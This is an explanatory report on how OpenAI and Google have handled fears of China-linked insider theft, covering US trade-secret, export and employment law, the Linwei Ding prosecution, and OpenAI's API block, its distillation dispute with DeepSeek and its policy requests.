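# How OpenAI and Google have handled fears of China-linked insiders, and the criticism they have drawn

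## What an insider threat is and which laws apply

OpenAI and Google build some of the world's most capable AI models, and since 2024 both have faced claims that staff, users or rivals linked to China are taking their technology. Both also hire from a field where a large share of the leading researchers studied in China. How can an AI company guard against theft for China without treating its Chinese-origin staff as suspects?

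An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, takes or leaks what an organisation protects. At an AI company, this includes source code, research results and model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

The group under suspicion is harder to define. PRC nationals are citizens of the People's Republic of China, whatever their US immigration status. Chinese-origin staff are a wider group that also includes naturalised and US-born employees of Chinese descent. Both groups are large. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a Just Security analysis of how export rules affect AI companies, cites a count in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China.

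### Four routes out of a company

AI technology can be taken from a company in at least four ways. In employee theft, an employee copies files for their own purposes, often to start or join a competitor. In state-directed espionage, a foreign government recruits or places an insider to take the files. Hackers can also break in from outside without help from staff. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, requires only those outputs, and customers can collect them through a company's API, the interface that outside developers use to query a model. OpenAI has accused the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of distillation.

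The Department of Justice (2021) lists China-related prosecutions that include examples of the first three. A scientist at a US petroleum company took information worth more than $1 billion and went to prison for 24 months. A jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of attempting economic espionage. Prosecutors charged four PRC nationals, three of them officers of the same ministry, over a worldwide hacking campaign. As that last case shows, a state can direct hackers as well as insiders, so a break-in traced to Beijing is not evidence against any of the victim's employees.

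Personnel vetting (background checks before hiring and monitoring afterwards) helps mainly against the first two routes. It may turn up an undisclosed second job or a pattern of downloads that doesn't fit the person's work. It is less likely to catch someone recruited by a competent intelligence service, which has good reason to pick people whose records look clean. It helps against hackers only when they need an accomplice or a careless employee, and it does nothing against distillation by customers.

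In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, Tromblay (2025) ranks insiders as the most damaging channel of Chinese economic espionage. If that is right, vetting is worth considerable effort. But the ranking covers industrial and defence technology in general. It may not hold for AI models because, unlike most of that technology, outsiders can pay to query them.

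### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes involving trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A company with poor security can therefore weaken the case against someone who steals from it. Both crimes cover much the same acts, including stealing, copying, downloading or sending a secret, knowingly receiving a stolen one, and attempting or conspiring to do any of this.

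Trade secret theft and economic espionage differ in the intent that prosecutors must prove. For trade secret theft, under 18 U.S.C. 1832, they must prove that the defendant intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the offence would harm the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Section 1831, on economic espionage, has none of these requirements, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) draws the same contrast and gives $250,000 as the maximum fine for individuals convicted of trade secret theft.

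| | Trade secret theft (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone but the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any |
| Intended or known injury to the owner | Required | Not required |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine, individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine, organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

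An engineer who copies chip designs for a private start-up in Shanghai, with no intent to benefit the Chinese government, commits trade secret theft. If the engineer intends the same files for a laboratory that the Chinese state controls, the crime is economic espionage. The law treats such a laboratory as a "foreign instrumentality", a term that also covers any company a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. Because the Chinese state is involved in so many firms, this definition can determine which crime applies.

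Section 1831 does not require that a foreign government asked for anything. An engineer can be guilty under it if he steals on his own initiative, hoping to please officials who have never heard of him. The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, includes a comment that sounds stricter, reserving the instruction for cases with evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". But the elements it gives the jury are the statute's own, and they do not include state direction. A conviction for economic espionage therefore does not by itself prove that Beijing directed the thief. This matters in the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged under both sections.

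Sentences can fall far below the maximum. In 2020 a federal judge in California found Hao Zhang, a Chinese citizen, guilty of both crimes, and Zhang received 18 months.

### Deemed exports

A company can also break the law by deliberately sharing technology with an employee. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses such exports.

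If an employee in San Francisco opens controlled source code on a screen shared with an engineer who is a PRC national on a work visa, the law treats this as an export of the code to China, even though the code never left the building. If the company would need a licence to send the code to China, it also needs one to show it to the engineer.

The engineer's ancestry does not affect how the rule applies. It would not apply if the engineer had a green card, because Bureau of Industry and Security guidance exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain others whom immigration law protects, such as refugees. If the engineer had instead become a British citizen, the Bureau would treat the release as an export to the United Kingdom, because its *Deemed Exports FAQs* generally go by a person's most recent citizenship.

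An employer must apply for a separate licence for each PRC national who falls under the rule, and must keep that person away from the controlled work until it gets an answer. Just Security explains that licence exceptions let nationals of some partner countries receive certain technology without an individual licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate, stricter rules for military technology, the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals.

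The government can also expand export controls quickly. On June 12, 2026 the Bureau told Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI and Google, that it needed a licence to release two of its models to foreign people of any nationality, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

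### What employment law allows

Export law therefore gives an employer a lawful reason to ask about citizenship in some jobs, but never about descent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with 15 or more staff from hiring, firing or assigning work on the basis of race or national origin. It protects PRC nationals working in the United States as well as Americans of Chinese descent.

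Title VII has a narrow security exception. An employer may refuse someone a post if a federal security programme, set up under a statute or executive order, imposes a requirement the person has not met, such as holding a security clearance. The exception does not cover a chief executive's private worry about spies.

In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII's ban on national-origin discrimination does not by itself forbid employers to prefer US citizens. It does forbid citizenship rules that have the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. Congress partly filled the gap in 1986 with 8 U.S.C. 1324b, which forbids employers with four or more staff to discriminate by citizenship status when hiring or firing. That statute has its own exception for discrimination required by a law, regulation, executive order or government contract.

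Section 1324b protects only some people from citizenship-status discrimination:

- US citizens and nationals;
- refugees and people with asylum;
- permanent residents, unless they fail to apply for naturalisation within six months of becoming eligible.

Our engineer on a work visa is not on the list, so an employer that declines to hire any visa holders does not violate section 1324b. The deemed-export rule applies to these same people. Permanent residents who never applied for citizenship are not subject to the export rule, but section 1324b does not protect them either. The section also covers only hiring and firing, so it does not help an employee whom a company keeps off a sensitive project.

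Other laws narrow this gap. Title VII covers assignments, so a rule that excludes PRC nationals but admits Indian or French ones invites a claim of national-origin discrimination. Federal courts in California have also allowed noncitizens to sue employers under an older civil rights statute, 42 U.S.C. 1981. A company that wants to keep Chinese engineers away from its model weights has a much stronger legal position if it can cite a specific export control rather than only a general fear.

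State law also limits how a company may investigate. If a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate, it must tell the candidate, get their written consent and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the subject of a counterintelligence assessment should not see it. Just Security, which favours stricter vetting for people with more access, has called for Congress to override such procedures for a few sensitive AI roles. But a candidate whom investigators wrongly flag may have no other way of finding out.

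### The China Initiative

Many Chinese-origin scientists have reason to doubt that investigators will judge them only by their conduct. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to counter Chinese espionage and technology theft. Its goals included bringing more trade secret cases and finding a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China was supposedly co-opting. To justify the focus on China, the department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state and that about 60 percent of trade secret theft cases had some link to China.

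The department never published a full list of the cases. In 2021, journalists at MIT Technology Review built a database of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then.

Neither figure is strong evidence on its own. Some of the accused were hackers in China who will probably never stand trial in America, which lowers the conviction rate, and a programme aimed at theft for China was always likely to charge many people with ties to China. A study by the lawyer Andrew Kim for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, is better evidence because it compares defendants with one another. Kim looked at Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2020 and, according to MIT Technology Review, found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged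 and significantly less likely to be convicted. This is what one would expect if prosecutors were charging them on weaker evidence.

The academic cases, which did not involve theft of trade secrets, did the most damage to the programme's reputation. About 30 percent of the 77 cases concerned researchers accused of hiding Chinese partners or funding, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET, although often the rules had not required disclosure or the partners did not exist. Some of the accused were guilty. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, had lied about taking part in a Chinese recruitment programme. But prosecutors also charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, over alleged failures to disclose ties to China, and a court dismissed every charge in January 2022, a year after the indictment (Yu, 2024, *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*).

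A month later the department ended the initiative. Its national security chief, Olsen, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), in which he defended the prosecutors' motives and called the threat from the Chinese government real and growing. But he conceded that grouping the cases under one label had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He also cited a chilling effect on science. A survey of US-based scientists of Chinese descent gives some idea of the size of that effect. One of the researchers wrote in The Diplomat that 72 percent of respondents had concerns about their professional safety and 42 percent feared scrutiny for routine academic work. The researchers ran the survey with the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative, and it did not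 measure opinion inside AI companies.

Some members of Congress want the programme back. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with instructions to restore it (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). Negotiators removed the instructions before the final vote in January 2026. The Asian American Scholar Forum credited the removal to a campaign by more than 1,000 academics (*Community Victory*, 2026).

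A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), goes further. It would set up a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party, with its own budget, and the initiative would expire after six years. It would prioritize prosecuting people and firms based in China and those acting as their agents, a test based on conduct and location rather than descent. But it also revives the old goal of a strategy for "nontraditional collectors", including researchers in labs. The bill cleared committee but was still awaiting a full House vote in late August 2026.

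Some defence lawyers think the revival has already happened without a law. In June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, spoke of a "China Initiative 2.0" and a large rise in investigations of researchers linked to China (Seth, 2026, *China Initiative 2.0*). He was describing what he sees in his own practice, and he said most of those investigations had not yet led to charges.

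## Google and the Linwei Ding case

The Justice Department kept pursuing cases of theft for China after it ended the China Initiative in 2022. One of the most prominent was against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer and Chinese national who copied more than 1,000 confidential files while he was looking for work in China and then setting up a company there. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand.

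### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019. He had finished college in Dalian, moved to California at 23, taken a master's degree and worked for two chip-design firms. As The Wire China describes his career in its account of the trial, nothing in it would have worried a recruiter. At Google, he developed software for the data centres that train its AI models. He signed an agreement to keep the company's secrets and stay out of competing businesses.

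In 2020 Ding began writing to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies over the next two years, with little result. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Ding and Yuan spoke in May. On May 21 Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal Google account. Rongshu offered him the job in June, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, and by the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

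Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. He continued until the spring of 2023. Prosecutors counted more than 1,200 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, and alleged that 105 of them were trade secrets.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three concern the TPU, an AI chip that Google designs, and the machines and software built around it. Two concern Google's systems for linking thousands of GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company. The last two concern a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

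None of the seven categories includes model weights, so someone with Ding's files could learn a good deal about how Google builds the supercomputers that train its models, but could not run Gemini, Google's main AI model. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the supercomputer system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or opened them after uploading them.

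Ding knew that Google's documents were confidential. In August 2022, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding put him off, saying that the documents were subject to confidentiality requirements but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job.

### Two start-ups in China

Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022, helping Rongshu look for investors while Google still employed him. ChatGPT came out during his stay. He and Yuan drew up a plan to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models, under the name Zhisuan ("smart computing"). Several well-known Chinese investment firms turned them down, and Ding left Rongshu in April 2023.

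Ding carried on with Zhisuan as his own company. In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator whose founder, Lu Qi, had once run Microsoft's search engine, Bing. According to prosecutors, he deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. His demonstration video presented Google's technology as his own product. He listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled. When MiraclePlus wrote to that address to ask for a phone call, Ding downloaded a voice changer. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him and later took a 7 percent stake in Zhisuan.

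That autumn Ding also sought support from the Chinese state. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. According to Ding, it would invest 10 million yuan alongside others, and provide computing power and project support if Lu took part in the company. The next day he met officials from a government technology zone in Chongqing. On November 24, 2023, he pitched Zhisuan at MiraclePlus's investor day in Beijing, where he showed a slide with a proposal to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank.

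### How Google found out

In theory, Google's controls could have caught Ding much earlier. The US Department of Justice lists them in its indictment. Google logged file transfers to outside storage, restricted network access for employees travelling in China, and compared badge scans with login locations. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account was active in another, an "Impossible Location Signal" would alert the security team.

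Google's monitoring of file transfers did not detect Ding's uploads in 2022 and 2023. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting had removed details, such as the author and the source folder, that the software used to recognise sensitive material. The software also tracks about six million uploads and downloads a day, which made Ding's harder to find.

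Google first noticed Ding in early December 2023, when he uploaded 66 more files to a personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and security staff suspected that he planned to leave and take colleagues with him. On December 8 an investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video while Ding was in China. Ding said he had no other job and no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted every confidential file he had, and Fuller closed the case.

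Ding had left his badge with his intern, who scanned it at his office on December 4, 6 and 8. As a result, Google's door records showed Ding in California on the day of the interview, while his laptop's internet address should have shown him in China. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the discrepancy. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google ordered staff back to the office, which may have made odd badge records look harmless.

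Later that month Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7. He resigned on December 26. Google discovered the larger theft only after someone outside the company told it about his pitch at the investor day. That person's identity is not publicly known.

Google then acted quickly, but not quickly enough to stop him from deleting evidence. It suspended his network access within about an hour of the tip but left his laptop working. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs before Google locked the laptop. The logs still recorded the uploads. Google collected his devices on January 4, 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on January 6, the day before his flight.

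The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft. That is generous, because Google's monitoring had caught only the 66 files from December. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". The number of uploads is a fair excuse for missing a few PDFs in 2022, but a poor one for not looking further on December 8, when an investigator already had Ding's name and could have checked his earlier uploads and his whereabouts. Google found both the uploads and the false badge scans as soon as it looked, on December 29.

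A citizenship rule would have been a poor substitute for these checks. By 2020 Ding was in the final stages of getting a green card, and the deemed-export rule does not cover permanent residents. His conduct gave him away, above all a second job that he advertised onstage in Beijing.

Google has said it cooperated with law enforcement, and prosecutors did not accuse it of any crime. After the verdict, Lee-Anne Mulholland, its vice president of regulatory affairs, thanked the jury in a statement quoted in Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). She said that stealing trade secrets "has serious consequences" and did not mention the company's own lapses.

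In May 2024, after Ding's arrest, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, released the Frontier Safety Framework. It sets out levels of security meant to prevent the theft of model weights for models that reach dangerous capabilities. Ding took documents about chips and data centres, so a company could follow the framework closely and still lose similar documents.

### From four counts to fourteen

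Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they raised the total to fourteen, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of secrets. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused. His order, quoted by Courthouse News, held that the statute does not require such involvement. But he had doubts about the prosecution from early on. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's running summary of the proceedings, *USA v. Ding*. Two months later he called it "dubious" that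 Ding had been trying to benefit China rather than himself.

During the FBI's search, officers broke down the door with a battering ram, pointed at least one gun at Ding and handcuffed him, while others brought his wife and five-year-old son outside, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). Agents then questioned Ding without reading him his rights, so the judge kept the interview out of the trial.

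The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. Ding's lawyers presented him as an ordinary Silicon Valley employee who took notes for his own use and planned a start-up before quitting. One of them, Lora Krsulich, told jurors that two powerful entities had come together to target one person. She also argued that prosecutors had to show, for each of the 105 documents, that the information was secret, protected and valuable because it was secret.

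Google's security failures could have helped that argument, but the law requires only reasonable measures to protect trade secrets, and Google had some. According to the indictment, only employees whose work related to the secrets could see them. Google's logs also showed that its systems denied Ding access to certain documents two days after he resigned.

Prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury that Ding's crime was to take Google's technology, build a business on it and offer to help a foreign government build the same thing, and that "it is not a crime to want to help China succeed". On January 29, after less than three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. Ding later argued that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Chhabria rejected that claim in June.

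### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

Prosecutors relied largely on what Ding did in late 2023 to prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese state. The US Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, points to investor presentations that cited Chinese policies on AI and to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. It also says he intended to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

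The difficulty was the order of events.

| Period | What Ding did with Google's secrets | Whom he was dealing with in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploaded the first large batches | Rongshu, a private start-up |
| August 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded more | Rongshu and private investors |
| September to November 2023 | No charged uploads | MiraclePlus, state-owned firms and local officials |
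| December 2023 | Downloaded his copies to his own computer | The Shanghai talent programme |

A thief must have the required intent when committing the theft, but Ding had already taken the secrets by the time he approached the state. Prosecutors made two arguments in response. In one, Boome said a jury could infer the earlier intent from the later conduct, since Ding ended up doing what he had planned all along. Chhabria called that "too great a leap" at a May 2026 hearing covered in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

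The other way was to treat the December downloads as a separate theft, because by then Ding was applying to the talent programme. Chhabria did not see how someone could steal the same files twice by moving them to a different medium. In June he also objected that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December downloads were a theft of trade secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

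On June 29 the judge upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. The timing helped the prosecution, since Ding had started copying files in the same month that he spoke to Rongshu's chairman about a job.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on August 20. He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in that government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

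That last remark is easier to dispute than the point about timing. A supplier who sells a state-owned company a better supercomputer expects to profit, but also expects the customer to benefit, and the statute covers benefits of any kind. If Ding had pitched to Lingang in April 2022 and started copying in May, the acquittal would have been much harder to justify.

Prosecutors had to prove only what Ding intended or knew, and they failed to do so. The Next Web reported that they had failed to prove he was "working for China", a higher bar that they never had to meet. Of the four ways technology leaves a company, the evidence supports only theft by an employee for his own ends. Ding's late contact with the Chinese state and the clumsiness of the scheme, both points for the defence, seem to have mattered most. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026)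 makes a similar point about timing and a defendant's ineptitude.

### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. Ding could also lose his green card because of the conviction.

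Ding's lawyer welcomed the August ruling, but Ding is still appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On October 19, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the case. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two of its venture funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in significant amounts of the entities' equity or debt.

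The legal basis for the sanctions is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. It requires sanctions on foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government is involved, so the August acquittal did not prevent them. The choice of targets is still odd. The list omits Rongshu, which was recruiting Ding when he began copying, but includes MiraclePlus, even though prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived it to get in.

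## OpenAI's measures against China, from the API block to the security overhaul

Ding took files from inside Google. OpenAI's best-known disputes with China have mostly concerned people outside the company, beginning with its own customers.

### The API block

In June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China to warn that it would block their access to its API from July 9. China had never been on the list of countries where OpenAI offers its services, but Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* explains that the company had enforced that list unevenly. It blocked Chinese internet addresses from the ChatGPT website, but developers in China could often use the API without a VPN, which disguises a user's location. OpenAI meant the July block to end that access.

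OpenAI explained only that it was blocking API traffic from regions it did not support. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) called the motive unclear. Lu suggested possible reasons, including new US rules on cloud services, anger at Chinese hackers, and worry that Chinese companies were training models on OpenAI's answers.

Whatever the motive, distillation is the only one of the four routes that the block could do much about. Neither a disloyal employee nor a hacker needs API access from China. Developers who wanted to distill OpenAI's models could still get around the block with a VPN, or with a router service that forwards requests and hides their origin from OpenAI. Companies in China could also reach the models through Azure, the cloud platform of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Microsoft published a guide to moving to Azure on the day news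 of the block spread. According to Lu, some Azure customers had used OpenAI's models to train their own, which Microsoft said broke its terms.

The developers Lu interviewed thought little had changed, except that OpenAI had made its policy official. But the block also sent business to OpenAI's Chinese competitors, which saw a chance to win customers. Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens (the small chunks of text by which AI companies measure usage) to people who switched, and Baidu made its flagship model free for the first time.

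### The dispute with DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek gave away the weights and reported very low training costs. Within days OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and opened an investigation with Microsoft.

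In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a new model to imitate them. A developer can also use the stronger model to clean up training data or to grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that the technique is common and often legitimate, and that OpenAI itself offers business customers tools for it. OpenAI complains that DeepSeek did it without permission and against its terms of service, which would be a breach of contract. It is harder to say whether it would also be theft, because OpenAI sells the answers.

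The public evidence of distillation was thin in 2025. DeepSeek's V3, the model from which it built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the House committee on China, treats this as a sign of how much distillation took place. But ChatGPT's answers are common on the internet, and a model trained on web pages can learn to identify itself the same way. Mahmood also estimates that DeepSeek's early effort probably needed only a few accounts and a few thousand samples, which is hard to reconcile with distillation on a huge scale. The committee had concluded in April 2025 that unlawful distillation was "highly likely".

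DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It conceded that V3 had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but thought its training method was probably good enough without them.

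DeepSeek's answer has some technical support. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not have copied it simply by asking questions, although CNAS notes that clever prompts can get models to reveal such reasoning. However, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek disclosed using synthetic (AI-generated) data but did not fully explain where it got the data for turning V3 into R1.

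OpenAI made a more specific accusation on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the same House committee. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers automatically. It also described networks of unauthorised resellers. Lu had described routers as one of the workarounds in 2024, so OpenAI was in effect admitting that its block had not worked.

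The memo is stronger evidence than a chatbot getting its own name wrong, because it identifies a group of users and a method. But the claim about the accounts comes from OpenAI's internal review, and outsiders cannot check it without the account records. Evidence that DeepSeek was collecting answers in 2026 does not prove that it built R1 that way. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from a think tank that favours a hard line on China, treats the two accusations as one.

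Like OpenAI, Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies' use of its models. It has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, mainly from China.

It seems clear by now that Chinese developers distil American models, but it isn't clear how much they gain from it. Nobody outside these companies has the data for a proper test, which CNAS, an advocate of tougher action, says would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

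In September 2026, American AI companies were still warning the authorities about distillation, and China was threatening countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain its AI models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but buying other people's conversations with a model is much harder to prevent. A developer who buys these conversations doesn't need to contact OpenAI.

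### What OpenAI asked Washington to do

OpenAI has also tried to influence US policy on its Chinese competitors. In March 2025 its vice president of global affairs, Lehane (2025), responded to a White House request for ideas on an AI Action Plan. He called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", and argued that its users gave up privacy and security because Chinese law requires the company to comply with demands for user data. He compared it with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and warned against using DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure because the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate them.

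Lehane based his requests on a Biden-era export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. His main proposals on China were:

- to keep China and countries aligned with it in the bottom tier, with no access to "democratic AI systems" and possibly with export controls on more types of chip;
- to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Communist Party, including Huawei's chips;
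- to protect American technology in top-tier countries' data centres, possibly by banning Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, "and models that violate user privacy" and pose security risks;
- to set cybersecurity and personnel security standards for those data centres, ideally in coordination with other governments.

News coverage made the third item sound broader than it was. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had asked the government to consider banning models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. In the original text, the ban is one of several security requirements that "could" apply to data centres, and Lehane did not propose to stop ordinary people from using DeepSeek. But his wording could cover every Chinese model or only those that violate privacy. In *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, Wiggers (2025) also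 found it unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's API, its downloadable models or both.

The privacy argument applies to people who use DeepSeek's own app or API, because their data goes to a company under Chinese law, but not to businesses that run the downloaded model on their own servers. The worry about manipulation applies to both groups, because a downloaded model could still have hidden flaws.

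Lehane gave no evidence for his claim of state control, and what was known about DeepSeek at the time does not establish it. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a private hedge fund he had co-founded, which funded its early work. Liang attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders in February 2025, which shows official favour, but many other executives were there too.

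Later evidence shows close ties between DeepSeek and the Chinese state, but not necessarily state control. FDD reports that China's military uses DeepSeek in its healthcare system, and CNAS links a psychological warfare unit to a system that runs on DeepSeek's models. On this evidence, the state uses DeepSeek's technology, which it could do without controlling the company. In the same submission, Lehane asked Washington to fund custom OpenAI-style models for national security work.

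The claim about subsidies is more plausible, at least for the industry as a whole. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the China committee, found that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. The finding covers several companies and came 20 months after OpenAI's submission. OpenAI did not oppose state support in principle, since Lehane also asked for tax credits, loans and government guarantees for American AI infrastructure.

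The better version of OpenAI's argument is that Beijing can make demands that a private company may be unable to refuse, whoever owns its shares. But this is equally true of every AI company in China, and calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" suggests something more specific about it.

Critics thought OpenAI was trying to get the government to hold back a competitor. SiliconANGLE headlined its article on the proposals "If you can't beat them, ban them?" OpenAI had a motive, because DeepSeek was giving away something close to what OpenAI charged for. Lehane wrote openly about expanding American market share and urged officials to think about the "Total Addressable Market", by which he meant the whole world except China and its few allies. The security concerns could still be valid, but OpenAI's commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence for them.

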